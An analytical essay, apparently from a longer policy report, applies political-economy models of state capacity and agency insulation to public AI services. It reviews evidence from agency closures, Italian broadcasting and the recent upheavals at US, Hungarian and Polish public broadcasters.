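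The risk of losing office also matters less for an investment that raises everyone's income directly. Besley and Persson distinguish the power to tax from "legal capacity", meaning the courts, judges and property registers that help people to trade and borrow. People gain from a working court whoever governs. In the basic model, the government has reason to give its opponents full legal protection, since it can tax their higher incomes. Only the tax on the extra income can be put to partisan use. With a tax rate of 30 per cent and the earlier value of θ, an extra unit of income is worth 1 + 0.3 × 0.48 = 1.14 to the government with a one-in-five chance of losing, and 1 − 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.95 to the one with a 60 per cent chance. The gap is 0.19, compared with 0.64 for tax revenue.

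A country can also get stuck in what Besley and Persson call an "investment trap", in which each party refuses to build up the power to tax because it expects the other to use it. A government that cannot raise much tax has to reward its supporters in cruder ways. In their example, it denies legal protection to businesses on the other side, which lowers the demand for workers and keeps wages down for its own side's employers. National income falls, and the next government does the same. The trap arises only when turnover is likely and a common need is unlikely. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a loose parallel, since refusing to build a public model does not stop politicians from wanting to influence AI, and may push them towards methods with less oversight.

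Besley and colleagues let their model run indefinitely, because a two-period model can't show where a country ends up, and they assumed that a tax system deteriorates unless governments maintain it. They found three possible long-run results. Where institutions share power well, the state grows and spends its money on public goods. Where they don't but the same group usually stays in office, the state also grows, but much of its revenue goes to that group's supporters. Where institutions are weak and power changes hands often, the state stays small and provides too few public goods. Whether a given rate of turnover does damage therefore depends on how well institutions share power.

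### Protecting the body instead of refusing to build it

In the models so far, a government decides how much to build but takes θ, the strength of the losing side's guarantees, as given. In practice it can often write those rules too. Under the simplified formula, a government that expects to lose office should want neutral rules, while one that expects to stay should resist them. For a government with a 60 per cent chance of losing, raising θ from 0.1 to a neutral 0.5 increases the value of investing from 0.84 to 1. For one with a 20 per cent chance, the same change reduces the value from 1.48 to 1.

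Even perfect neutrality only brings the value back to 1, which is break-even before building costs. Neutral rules can therefore remove an objection to a public AI service, but a government still needs another reason to build it, such as a common need or a direct gain in incomes.

The political scientist Terry Moe made an informal version of the insulation argument in 1989. A group that wins power can create an agency, but its opponents may control that agency after the next election, so the group protects it while it can. According to the reading notes in Wikisum's *Moe*, the group can write detailed legislation that limits what the agency may do, fill it with professionals who will guard their own independence, and limit the number of political appointees. It can also oppose provisions for political oversight, put the agency in a friendly part of government, and give the courts a bigger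 role in the agency's decisions.

Moe treated political uncertainty as a feature of democracy that affects every group. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, let it vary and got different results. In his game, two parties compete for office repeatedly, each with a fixed chance of winning. The winner runs its own programme and decides whether to scrap the other party's. When it first takes office, it can also insulate its programme, which then survives permanently but delivers only a fraction of its full value.

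His formula gives the smallest share of its value that a programme must keep for insulation to be worthwhile when the rival leaves its own programme unprotected. Suppose that each party values next term's benefits at 90 per cent of this term's and gets half of its normal benefit when both programmes are running. A party that wins one election in five will insulate if the programme keeps at least 44 per cent of its value. The threshold is 71 per cent for a party that wins half the time and 90 per cent for one that wins four times in five. The weak party accepts a badly hampered programme because it would otherwise have nothing in most years. The strong party expects to be back in office soon and can rebuild whatever its opponents scrap.

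De Figueiredo also found that close competition can make insulation unnecessary. Parties that expect to alternate in office can leave each other's programmes alone, because each knows that the other will soon be able to retaliate. With the same patience as before, an evenly matched pair can keep such a truce if each gets more than 55 per cent of its maximum benefit while both programmes run. If one party wins 80 per cent of the time, the figure rises to 82 per cent, because the dominant party has little to fear from retaliation. The truce matters most in parliamentary systems, where a majority can repeal a programme and its statutory protection together. Moe and his co-author Caldwell had argued that insulation by statute works in the United States because so many people can block a new law.

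Two cases in de Figueiredo's paper support the idea that only weak parties insulate their policies from opponents. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress in 18 of the 30 Congresses between 1871 and 1931, and Democrats in 5. Republicans generally raised tariffs, Democrats cut them, and Republicans raised them again. The Republicans never tried to protect their tariffs from reversal. In 1934, the Democrats moved much of the power over tariffs from Congress to the president, because presidents of either party tended to favour freer trade.

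The other case is American radio. In 1927 broadcasters, listeners and religious groups all wanted a regulator to sort out the congested airwaves, and hardly anyone opposed them. Congress gave the new Federal Radio Commission wide discretion, limited mainly by a duty to serve "the public interest", and let each commissioner decide licences in one of five regions. The 1934 law that created the Federal Communications Commission kept the same standard. De Figueiredo argues that the founders allowed this discretion because they were confident they would not lose control. Nearly a century later, Brendan Carr invoked the same standard when he threatened broadcasters' licences. The case is therefore also a warning that secure coalitions have little reason to consider how a distant successor might use a vague power.

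Ting, Snyder and colleagues (2011) reached a similar conclusion in *Elections and Reform*, using a model of government jobs. American states once gave these jobs to party supporters, a practice critics called the spoils system, and later adopted civil services that hire on merit and protect staff from political dismissal. In the model, voters who back the party in office get benefits from the spoils system, and experienced staff deliver more of them, so the incumbent party has an advantage at the next election. A change of system takes effect only after that election. The incumbent cares about winning and about the party's next two candidates.

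An incumbent who expects their party to lose the next election can replace the spoils system with a civil service. The party's next candidate loses the advantage of the spoils system but was likely to lose anyway, and the winning party can't use the system against the candidate who follows. An incumbent who expects the party to win keeps the spoils system or brings it back. In one of Ting and colleagues' calculations, the chance of reform is over 10 per cent when experienced staff give a moderate advantage, and under 2 per cent when the advantage is twice as big.

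By the same reasoning, civil services should not last, since any party that becomes confident of winning has a reason to return to patronage. Ting and colleagues accept that real civil services have been much more durable than this reasoning implies. They suggest that voters may punish politicians who degrade the government, and that civil servants lobby to keep their protections. A public AI body with many satisfied users and a skilled staff might gain similar defenders, but a new one would have neither.

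### What protection costs

Moe thought that insulating agencies from political control made them much less effective, and wrote that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." A group that fears its successors chooses rules that it would never choose on technical grounds. Its opponents usually have some say in the law too, and they want the agency to fail or at least be easy to interfere with, so they ask for appeals, hearings and ways for politicians to intervene. Presidents then add controls of their own. Moe traced these pressures in the American regulators of consumer products, workplace safety and the environment. He thought that the workplace safety regulator, for instance, had awkward rules that labour had demanded because it feared future governments, and a fragmented structure that business had won in the negotiations.

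Rigid rules would be especially ill-suited to public AI. A law that fixed a model's training data and methods would make it harder for a hostile minister to change them, but it would also stop engineers from keeping up as models go out of date within months. Limits on political oversight would also weaken the people best placed to notice that the public AI body has started to serve its suppliers.

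De Figueiredo thought Moe overstated the damage done by insulating programmes from political opponents. A party will not choose insulation that would ruin its programme, so the harm has a limit. Parties that govern most of the time have no reason to insulate, so fear of losing power can't explain why their agencies work badly. The harm falls on the programmes of weak parties, whose agencies then look less competent than those of stronger parties.

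A democratic objection to insulation is that voters should be able to change what the state does. Stephenson (2008), in *Optimal Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, argued that moderate insulation brings policy closer to what the majority wants, because any elected politician's views will differ somewhat from the majority's. Suppose the typical voter is at 0 on a left-right scale and presidents alternate between −1 and +1. If an agency's staff are at 0.2, and policy ends up halfway between them and the president, it alternates between −0.4 and 0.6. The staff's bias pulls the average slightly off centre, but policy is always closer to the typical voter than either president is. Staff who were far from the voter and had complete control would make things worse. For a public chatbot, this favours rules that slow down political changes over rules that forbid them.

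### A research data centre and a public chatbot

The models give different predictions for the two kinds of public AI, summarised below.

| Government's prospects | Research data centre | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to stay in office | Builds it if the price is acceptable | Has the strongest motive to build, and little motive to insulate |
| Likely to lose | Still has reason to build, if it will open in time | Declines, or builds only with rules that would hold |

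A research data centre resembles the courts in Besley and Persson's model. Researchers, hospitals and firms use it under any government, and the incumbent's supporters share in whatever growth it produces. A successor could redirect some of the computing time to its own projects, but that is a small part of the centre's value. The models therefore imply that a government's chance of losing office should have only a modest effect on whether it builds one. Left-wing and right-wing governments that both wanted strong universities should reach similar decisions.

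Besley and Persson's model fits maintenance less well, because it assumes that public capacity costs nothing to run and that every government uses all of it, whereas a data centre is expensive to run. A successor deciding whether to keep paying faces a choice closer to the one de Figueiredo studies, which is whether to scrap a rival's programme. If both parties get 90 per cent of the benefit they could hope for, a truce can hold even when one of them wins four elections in five. The danger would come from a successor that saw little use in research computing or wanted the money for something else, not from one that wanted to use it as a weapon.

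A public chatbot is more like tax revenue in Besley and Persson's model, because part of its value depends on who controls it. The governing party could shape what it tells people about migration or the government's record, and the party out of office would be harmed. An incumbent that expects to lose would rather not create that power. A truce is unlikely to help. De Figueiredo's truce requires each party to get more than half of its maximum benefit when both restrain themselves, and a party that mainly wants slanted answers gets little from a neutral service. His players also know everything that has happened, so they can punish a breach, but the opposition may never learn that a chatbot's private answers have become slanted.

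Under both sets of models, a government that expects to stay in office has the strongest reason to build a chatbot it could slant and the weakest reason to protect it from interference. Citizens should then worry most about services from governments that look unbeatable, though critics tend to warn about what happens when power changes hands. A government behind in the polls would accept stricter rules but may have too little time left to build anything.

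Rules that insulate a public AI service may not hold if a successor can undo them quickly. In Ting and colleagues' model, an incoming government must keep the inherited system for one term, but a minister who controls a public chatbot could have its standing instructions rewritten in an afternoon. Insulation would therefore need a separate legal body to run the service, and in a parliamentary system even that would last only until the majority changed the law. Releasing the model's weights would protect the model permanently, much like insulation in de Figueiredo's game, but it would not keep the official service neutral, because a successor could run the same model with different instructions.

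### Assumptions that could break the argument

Restraint makes sense only if a successor could not easily build the same thing. In Besley and Persson's two-period model, the second government has no time to invest, so a power that the first government does not build stays unbuilt. That is a reasonable simplification for a tax authority, which may take decades to create, but not for a chatbot. A new government could download an open model, add its own instructions and launch a service within months. If so, a cautious incumbent gives up the benefits of a public chatbot and gains almost no protection. Fear of a successor should therefore discourage investment in assets that are slow to assemble, such as linked health and tax records, more than in the chatbot itself.

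Private substitutes also weaken the argument. People who distrust a government chatbot can use a private one, whereas taxpayers cannot choose a different tax authority. If only a tenth of a service's value depends on who governs, the value of building it at a 60 per cent chance of losing rises from 0.84 to 0.98, before building costs. A government that still refuses to build is then more likely to be concerned about cost or whether anyone would use the service. Who governs matters more again if the state makes its chatbot compulsory, or if private companies also give in to government pressure.

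Chips lose their value quickly, which can reverse the prediction for a data centre if the government builds it quickly enough. Suppose a computer opens two years before an election and stays useful for five years. The incumbent controls it for at least two of the five. With a 60 per cent chance of defeat, its average chance of being out of office over those five years is 36 per cent, and with θ at 0.1 the value of building rises from 0.84 to 1.22. If construction takes up the whole term, the computer opens after the election and the value is 0.84 again.

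Besley and Persson also assume that nothing the government builds affects its chance of re-election. In Ting and colleagues' model, by contrast, incumbents keep patronage because it wins votes. A popular public AI service might win votes too, by saving people time on tax forms or by giving the government something to show for its spending. A government that is narrowly behind would then have a reason to build the service and launch it before the election, even though Besley and Persson's model implies that it should not.

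## Statistical studies of turnover, investment and survival

Economists and political scientists have tested the models' predictions on records of elections, budgets and closures. Public AI is too new to test this way, so the evidence comes from land grants, state budgets, civil service laws, federal agencies and television news. The results apply to a data centre or a chatbot only as far as it resembles the cases studied.

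### Building less under electoral threat

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) held power for more than seventy years, partly by handing out favours to loyal voters. Its governments also distributed farmland as *ejidos*, communal holdings whose members could not sell the land and lost their rights to it if they moved away. Officials decided where each new ejido would go, and placing one far from the municipal headquarters raised the cost of supplying its people with water, electricity and schools for decades. *Political Competition and State Capacity* (Fergusson, Larreguy and Riaño, 2022) uses that distance to measure how capable the PRI was willing to let local government become.

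They reasoned that a threatened PRI would want public services to stay expensive. Its opponents had no network for distributing favours and could only promise services, so cheaper services would have made those promises more attractive. Cheaper services would also have left the PRI more money for favours, but that gain shrank as its network weakened.

The test depends on a national economic crisis in the late 1950s, which set off protests by peasants, workers, teachers and students. By the early 1960s the party faced serious challengers in some places and very few in others. Fergusson and colleagues compared 17,338 ejidos in 2,424 municipalities to see whether the distances to ejidos changed more after 1960 where the opposition was stronger. Before 1960 the strength of the opposition made no clear difference. Afterwards, new ejidos were about 3.2 kilometres farther out, or 19 per cent of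 the average distance, in municipalities where the opposition was one standard deviation stronger.

They measured the opposition by its vote in the 1980s, because fraud had made earlier results unreliable. Remote settlement might therefore have caused the opposition, rather than the reverse. To address this, they also measured opposition by counting newspaper reports of unrest in the 1960s, which gave a slightly smaller effect of 2.4 kilometres. They then used only the part of the opposition vote that could be explained by droughts in the 1950s, which the PRI could not have influenced, and the estimate rose to 7 kilometres. Drought could also have changed which land was available to give away, but the effect remained when they allowed for this. They found no sign that contested municipalities received poorer land or more ejidos.

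The result agrees with Besley and Persson's prediction that a threatened government builds less, but the motive is different. In their model, a government worries about what its opponents will do with a stronger state after they win, whereas the PRI had reason to worry that a stronger state would help its opponents win. Its opponents seldom won, because of the fraud, and took only 17 of roughly 2,400 municipalities. A government with the PRI's motive might avoid even a neutral public AI service if it expected voters to trust its rivals more to run one. Garfias's *Elite Competition and State Capacity Development*, also about Mexico, is closer to Besley and Persson. It argues that rulers with strong rivals don't expect to last, so they build up the state mainly when those rivals are temporarily weak.

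### Public investment in American states

*The Dynamics of Public Investment under Persistent Electoral Advantage* (Azzimonti, 2013) looked at 47 American states from 1970 to 2011. Its model assumes that both parties value roads and other public capital equally, since these raise everyone's income, but that each also wants to spend money on its own areas. A party that rarely wins has little reason to save when its rivals will probably spend the proceeds. Turnover can therefore reduce investment that benefits everybody, so a research data centre may be less safe from this problem than predicted.

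Azzimonti found 51 cases where the historically weaker party in a state won a majority of legislative seats. In the first year of the new majority, the share of spending that went to capital projects was 4 to 6 per cent below the state's own average. Capital projects take up about 9.4 per cent of state spending, so the fall is only about half a percentage point. Grants to local governments, a rough measure of money for supporters' areas, were 3 to 5 per cent above their average, although the statistical evidence is weaker. The fall in investment was not clearly distinguishable from zero in later years.

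Outside the South, states where one party dominated for decades also invested a larger share of their budgets. Azzimonti estimates that a state with dominance one standard deviation above the average had an investment share about 13 per cent larger than usual. The relationship disappears in the South. States under long Democratic control invested less, however dominant the party was, so investment depends on a party's priorities as well as its chances of staying in power.

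An earlier study by Besley, Persson and Sturm found the opposite, with states investing more when the parties were closely matched. They argued that parties in a tight race try to attract swing voters with policies that promote growth. Their data began in 1950. Azzimonti repeated the calculation with data starting in 1970 and found that the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Azzimonti thinks the earlier result came mostly from 1965 to 1972, when the Voting Rights Act changed who could vote in the South. It is therefore unclear from the American evidence whether competition itself helps or harms investment. A Norwegian study by Fiva and Natvik, which Azzimonti cites, does support the idea that governments with better chances of re-election invest more.

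Even if Azzimonti is right, an effect of half a percentage point is too small to explain why a government would refuse to build a data centre, though it could delay one or reduce its size. The figures also combine every kind of capital spending, and a state legislature's choice between a bridge and a local grant is only loosely comparable to a national decision about computing.

### Letting an agency run down

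The studies of investment barely cover what happens after a government has built something. Besley and Persson assumed in their basic model that every government would use the state's full power to tax. Snowberg and Ting (2022) argue in *An Organizational Theory of State Capacity* that the recent history of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) contradicts this. Between 2010 and 2017 the IRS lost about 25 per cent of its enforcement staff and 15 per cent of its budget after inflation. The share of individual taxpayers it audited fell from 0.9 to 0.5 per cent.

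The cuts affected taxpayers unequally. Audit rates fell for high earners, partly because the units that handle complicated returns lacked resources, but stayed relatively high for very poor people who could claim a tax credit. Snowberg and Ting attribute this pattern to the Republican-controlled Congress. A Democrat was president for most of the period, so the agency's opponents could weaken it without controlling the White House. A public AI body could decline in a similar way if its chatbot kept answering questions after the people who update it and check its errors had left.

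Snowberg and Ting use the IRS to motivate a new model and do not test the case statistically. They do not compare the agency with others that had similar cuts, so the figures alone cannot distinguish hostility to tax collection from a general wish to save money.

In their model, the state consists of layers of staff, and each layer passes the problems it cannot solve up to the next one. An incumbent decides which layers will work in the next period. As its chance of staying in office falls, it idles more of them, starting with those that handle the hardest problems. Closely matched parties maintain the state best when they broadly agree on policy and worst when they disagree sharply. This may partly explain why studies of different places and periods reach conflicting results on competition. The model also suggests that a research computing centre, which both parties might want, would be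 easier to keep staffed than a chatbot that they wanted for different purposes.

### When parties gave up patronage

Models of insulation predict that a party will protect the civil service from politics when it expects to lose. Ting and colleagues tested that prediction against the dates when American states set up general merit systems, from 1883 in New York to 1989 in West Virginia. Texas had not adopted one when they wrote in 2011. They looked at states where one party had controlled the legislature for most of the previous twenty years, and measured the party's underlying support by votes for president and the US Senate, because patronage could have distorted state elections.

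Support for the dominant party fell from about 61 to 56 per cent over the two decades before reform, then levelled off. The decline also appeared in states where that party still held both the legislature and the governorship when it passed the reform. Ting and colleagues found a similar pattern in 122 cities that adopted civil service rules before 1940, with a sharp fall in the last six years before adoption. They had to use voting figures from each city's surrounding county.

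Republicans controlled both houses of Michigan's legislature for four decades until the 1932 election. The share of incumbent state employees who left their jobs rose from 11.3 per cent in the year before that election to 22.9 per cent in the first year of Democratic control. Michigan had no civil service law at the time. It adopted one in 1937, when the Republicans no longer controlled the legislature. A local newspaper had argued that the state was "no longer politically safe for either Democrats or Republicans". The reform therefore came from the party that had usually lost, as de Figueiredo's model of insulation would predict.

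The evidence consists of graphs and does not compare states that reformed in a given year with similar states that did not. The averages fit a party that worries about the future better than one that expects to lose the next election, because a party with 56 per cent of the vote is less safe than before but still ahead. States also faced other pressures to reform, such as Congress's 1939 requirement of merit hiring in state welfare, health and unemployment agencies that received federal grants, although only six states passed general reforms between 1938 and 1941.

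Arkansas and New Mexico repealed their first civil service laws within two years, and Connecticut and Louisiana within eight. The Kansas legislature left its law in place but refused to fund it. Tennessee's law let the governor grant broad exemptions, which he did almost immediately. A new public AI body could be vulnerable in the same ways.

### Which agencies and programmes die

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) lists 426 federal agencies that the United States created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59 per cent) had closed. The article gives the share as 62 per cent, which doesn't match its own count. Lewis estimated how an agency's risk of closure in any year depended on who was in power and on other circumstances.

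| Circumstance | Estimated effect on the yearly risk of closure |
|---|---|
| President from a different party than when the agency began | 67 per cent higher |
| One party holds the presidency and Congress | About twice as high |
| Republican president, whoever created the agency | 46 per cent higher |
| Country at war | About 2.6 times as high |
| Unemployment one percentage point higher | 8 per cent higher |
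| Agency created by law instead of by executive order | About half |

The risk of closure was greatest when one party had created an agency while in full control of government and the other party later gained full control. Lewis added up the separate effects and put the increase in risk at 236 per cent, but effects in this kind of model multiply, which makes the risk nearly five times as high. Such an agency was about 20 per cent less likely to survive ten years and 25 per cent less likely to survive thirty. The effect of unemployment was small and only weakly significant, and Lewis later reported that work with Daniel Carpenter had found closures to be less likely when money was tight. This is evidence against cost being the main reason governments close agencies, though it does little to explain why they decline to create them.

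De Figueiredo's truce between rival parties seems to have held only in part. Many agencies outlived hostile governments, but those governments did raise the risk of closure. The effect of Republican presidents also shows that some closures came from a general preference for smaller government rather than hostility to the party that created the agency.

Lewis counted an agency as closed if it lost its name, location and original functions, even when other parts of government took over its work. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the Department of Transportation inherited its remaining duties. Four drug enforcement agencies count as closures because the government merged them into the Drug Enforcement Administration, which supporters of drug enforcement probably welcomed. For a public AI service, many closures of this kind would look more like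 repurposing than defunding. Lewis also left out educational and research institutions, so the data exclude the bodies that most resemble a national computing centre.

Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, studied individual federal programmes, which can end while the agencies that run them survive. They found that restructuring and termination were common, and that a Congress was most likely to change, cut or end an inherited programme when its partisan make-up differed substantially from that of the Congress that created the programme. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that the sample covered all 2,059 programmes established between 1971 and 2003, and that closures spiked in Ronald Reagan's first year as president. Reagan had also promised to shrink the government, so the spike could reflect his allies' objections to the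 Democrats' programmes or to spending in general. Because the study includes budget cuts, it comes closer than the agency data to measuring the main danger for a computing programme, which is that a new majority can reduce its annual funding without passing a law to abolish it.

### Whether insulation helps an agency survive

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) examines whether protection from the president makes agencies last longer. It might not, because the election that a party fears could also bring in a majority that removes the protection. The study covers 423 agencies and five features: creation by law, exemption from presidential reorganisation, exemption from normal White House budget review, fixed terms for leaders, and limits on how many leaders can come from one party.

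He concluded that insulated agencies had a significantly longer expected life. He argues that the typical member of Congress changes views more slowly than the presidency changes hands. An agency that the president cannot steer therefore stays closer to what Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to close it. Fixed terms and party balance are useful for testing this idea because they limit a president's influence without making an agency much harder to abolish.

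Lewis had no measure of agencies' policies, so he assumed without showing that the insulated ones stayed closer to Congress. Congress also chose which agencies to insulate, and it may have protected the ones with the broadest support, which would have lasted longer anyway. Insulation from the president offers little defence against Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, was outside the president's control from its creation in 1972, but it closed in 1995 after Republicans won a majority in Congress.

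The Swedish evidence is less encouraging for fixed terms. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization* traces every agency in the Swedish executive between 1960 and 2014. All agency heads there serve fixed terms, so a new government inherits people its opponents chose. Agencies were considerably more likely to be closed when an ideological opponent of the government had appointed their head. The paper argues that governments reorganise agencies to escape constraints left by earlier governments. This fits Moe and Caldwell's view that statutory protection works less well in parliamentary systems. The comparison does not prove that fixed terms cause closures, since governments may also dislike what these agencies do. But it suggests that protecting the director of a public AI body without protecting the body itself could lead a hostile government to close or reorganise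 the body instead.

An agency can also survive without working well. *The Independent Agency Myth* (Devins and Lewis, 2023) compares independent agencies with the expectations that they will have expertise, stay out of politics and keep policy stable. An AI service could keep its legal form for decades and still fail on any of these.

### What a new government gained from controlling RAI

Agency records show whether a public body survives, but not how much its output changes under a new government. In a 2012 study, the economists Ruben Durante and Brian Knight measured this for RAI, Italy's public broadcaster. The governing coalition largely controlled RAI, and the 2001 election moved power from the centre-left to the centre-right under Silvio Berlusconi. They compared television news content before and after the change, then used surveys in which Italians named their favourite news programme.

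News on public television moved to the right after the election. Right-leaning viewers became more likely to choose public channels, while many left-leaning viewers switched to RAI's third channel, which remained under the influence of the left. Durante and Knight found that these choices partly offset the shift in what people saw, because some viewers whom the new slant might have influenced switched away from it.

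The shift in content supports an assumption behind Besley and Persson's argument, that a successor can use an inherited public asset for its own benefit. The viewers' response suggests that this benefit is smaller than the change in content implies, at least where people have alternatives. The third channel worked rather like a guaranteed share for the losing side, which makes turnover less damaging in the theoretical models. Having different AI models or operators within one public service might have the same effect.

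The study covers a single change of government, and the case is unusual because the incoming prime minister also owned the main private television network. Viewers who disliked the new public bulletins had fewer independent alternatives than they would have had elsewhere, which may have made control of RAI more valuable. The surveys record which programme people said they preferred, but don't show whether the slant changed anyone's vote.

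Italian viewers could switch because they knew roughly which side each channel favoured. Users of a public chatbot would find a slant harder to notice, so fewer might leave. In that case, the RAI figures would understate what a successor government could gain from controlling the chatbot.

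## Public broadcasters

Other countries have used different safeguards to try to prevent the kind of government control that tilted RAI's news. The United States approved funding in advance, Hungary required a two-thirds vote for appointments, Britain gave the BBC a ten-year charter, and Germany divided control among its sixteen states. All four safeguards have come under strain since 2009.

### Advance funding in the United States

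The United States has nearly 360 public television stations and 1,200 public radio stations, owned by universities, school districts, state agencies and local non-profits. Federal money reached them through the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB), a private non-profit that Congress set up in 1967. The law barred the CPB from running stations and set a formula for distributing its grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Broadcasting* (2026). A hostile president could therefore do little to change what the stations broadcast, but could try to cut off their federal funding.

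The Carnegie Commission, the private inquiry that proposed the CPB, wanted to fund it with a tax on television sets so that its income would not depend on the yearly budget. Congress chose the yearly budget instead. In 1975 it began approving the CPB's money two years ahead, though Gerald Ford's White House had asked for five. A House committee argued that advance funding would reduce both the risk and the appearance of political control, since politicians who disliked a programme could no longer punish it in the next budget.

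In March 2025, when Republicans already controlled both houses and the presidency, Congress approved $535 million for 2027 under this system. It rescinded the money four months later.

The White House had first targeted the CPB's board. The president appoints its nine directors with the Senate's consent, and no more than five may belong to one party. In April 2025, the administration tried to dismiss three directors when four seats were already empty, which would have left too few for a valid vote. One of the three, Laura Ross, was a Trump nominee who had joined the board in 2018. The CPB sued, arguing that the president could not dismiss directors of a private organisation. A judge declined to block the dismissals while the case continued, and the directors eventually left.

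On 1 May 2025 an executive order, "Ending Taxpayer Subsidization of Biased Media", sought to end federal funding of the two national networks, National Public Radio (NPR) and the Public Broadcasting Service (PBS). The Department of Education cancelled a grant for children's programmes the next day. On 24 July a law withdrew about $1.1 billion in funding for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) for 2026 and 2027. Neither chamber's budget writers proposed further funding, and on 5 January 2026 the CPB announced that its board had voted to dissolve it.

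Advance funding failed to protect the CPB because Congress can cancel approved money by an ordinary law. In one respect, cancelling money is easier than approving it, because a special procedure prevents the Senate minority from blocking a president's request to withdraw spending. Approving money two years ahead only forced the CPB's opponents to pass one extra law, and the five years that Ford wanted would have done no more. A separate tax might have protected the CPB better, but a party with full control of government could probably have repealed that too.

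The executive order gave bias as its reason, and cost is a poor explanation for the closure because the CPB's grant was less than a hundredth of one per cent of federal spending. The case fits Lewis's finding that agencies are most at risk when the party that did not create them gains full control of government. But Republicans also had full control in Trump's first term, when his budgets proposed ending the CPB's funding and Congress kept funding it. This time Republicans in Congress were willing to go along, and no rule about the timing of payments could affect that.

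The CPB's main grants had supplied 10.6 per cent of public television's income and 6 per cent of public radio's in 2024, and a much larger share at some rural stations. Some stations have announced cuts or plans to close. NPR and PBS are still operating, but with less money. Most of the network survived because the federal government never owned it and most of its income came from other sources, so Congress could close only the CPB, which distributed the federal money.

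The closure also ended non-political work. The CPB managed federal grants for emergency-warning equipment at local stations, a programme that received $136 million between 2022 and 2025. In August 2025 it told the government that it could no longer manage the grants. A government planning public AI could take this as a reason to put a research data centre and a chatbot in separate organisations. If one body ran both, researchers might lose their computing time in a dispute over the chatbot's answers.

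### Hungary's two-thirds rule

Hungary's public media lost their independence while keeping their funding. Their legal protection still met the standards of the EU's media freedom law in 2025, when *Media Capture Monitoring Report* (Nemeth, 2025) found that they had no effective independence. Hungarian law required balanced news and guaranteed autonomy from the state. Parliament elected the regulator, the Media Council, by a two-thirds vote, which would normally force rival parties to agree on candidates.

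In 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won more than two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament and filled all five places on the Media Council by itself. The members' nine-year terms, which were meant to prevent one-party control, then protected Fidesz's choices. Shortly before the 2022 election the council's chair resigned early, so Fidesz could install a replacement for another nine years regardless of the result.

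The Media Council oversaw a single fund, MTVA, which financed and produced the public channels' programmes. After the 2010 election the public media dismissed more than 1,600 journalists and other staff in several rounds and hired people closer to the government. Editors told reporters which words to use and which topics to drop, and ministry press officers told them what to emphasise. In a leaked recording from 2019, a senior editor told staff that the institution did not support the opposition and that anyone who disagreed should resign.

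One monitoring study of the main evening news from February to July 2025 found that government politicians received 73 per cent of politicians' airtime and the opposition 27 per cent. Ministers make more news than their opponents in any country, so those figures alone prove little, but the tone of the bulletins is stronger evidence of bias. They presented the government favourably and mentioned Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party led in nearly all the polls, almost only in connection with scandals.

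Fidesz lost the April 2026 election to Tisza by a landslide despite controlling the broadcaster. For two days after the vote, the news on the main channel, M1, seemed to change its tone, but only because the managers in charge of political content had disappeared, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts media law, effectively abolishing current public media* (2026). The old tone had returned by the time Magyar came in for interviews that Wednesday. He promised to "shut down this lie factory".

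Parliament passed his media law on 23 June by 145 votes to 39, eleven days after Tisza introduced it. The law ended the terms of the Media Council's members and the broadcasters' senior managers, dissolved the old organisations, and divided their work between a radio and television company and a news agency. A new nine-member board will oversee the companies' independence and finances and approve large contracts. The governing party, opposition parties and media professionals each nominate three members (Sorbán, 2026, *Comprehensive structural reform of public service broadcasting*). An 18-member council, with delegates from bodies such as the Academy of Sciences and the churches, will write a charter modelled on the BBC's.

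A government minister was in charge of Hungary's public media companies until they had new heads, as Lengyel (2026) reported in *Benyújtotta a közmédia átalakítását célzó törvénycsomagot a Tisza, itt vannak a részletek* when Tisza introduced the bill. On 7 July the public channels went off the air for some hours and showed an apology for years of lying. Other programmes soon came back, but M1 broadcast no news for 44 days. Il Post's *La tv pubblica ungherese ha ripreso a trasmettere i telegiornali* (2026) reports that some managers and journalists lost their jobs in that time and that an interim team took over the bulletins.

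Orbán called the suspension "despotic" and told people to follow private media close to his party, according to *Државни медији у Мађарској без информативног програма* (Јаковљевић, 2026). Many of his supporters could easily do so, because friendly investors had bought much of the private press while he was in power. Some of these supporters may never return to the public channels, however fair the new bulletins are.

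### Whether force repeats the problem

Poland's new government had acted even faster in December 2023, with weaker legal backing. The nationalist Law and Justice party (PiS) had ended the terms of the public broadcasters' boards soon after it won power in 2015, and the next year it gave the power to appoint board members to a new council it controlled. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in December 2016 that the change unlawfully excluded the regulator named in the constitution, but PiS left the system in place. TVP, the state television company, became openly partisan.

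Donald Tusk's coalition took office on 13 December 2023. It could not change the media law, because President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, could veto any bill and the coalition lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override him. The culture minister used company law instead. On 20 December he dismissed the managers of TVP, Polish Radio and the news agency, acting for the state as their only shareholder. The news channel TVP Info went off the air, PiS politicians staged a sit-in, and the main evening bulletin missed a day before a new programme replaced it.

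Duda then vetoed 3 billion zloty in funding for the public media. The minister responded by putting the companies into liquidation, which let him appoint liquidators to run them while they stayed on air. In January 2024 the Constitutional Tribunal, by then made up of judges chosen by PiS, ruled against the takeover, and Tusk's government did not accept the ruling.

PiS had insulated TVP through the council that appointed its managers, but this failed because TVP was also a company with a single owner. A government that sets up its public AI body as a state-owned company could leave the same gap, since a minister who holds all the shares may find a way around a media or AI law that protects the managers.

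Hungary's takeover has a firmer legal basis, because parliament changed the law first. It still borrowed methods from Fidesz. Both governments used a large majority to rewrite the media law soon after an election, removed people before their terms ended, and replaced journalists. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Orbán's government had broken EU law by ending the data protection commissioner's term early during a reorganisation. Fidesz could make a similar complaint about the 2026 law, and has already criticised the lack of public consultation.

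There is still a good case for acting quickly. Fidesz had filled the Media Council until about 2030, so a new government that respected those appointments would have left its opponents in charge of the news for a whole parliamentary term. The International Press Institute's *Hungary* (2026) accepts that a fast procedure was justified and considers the law broadly in line with European standards. It notes that the law also provides multi-year funding, and that the government has promised a fuller bill with proper consultation in the autumn.

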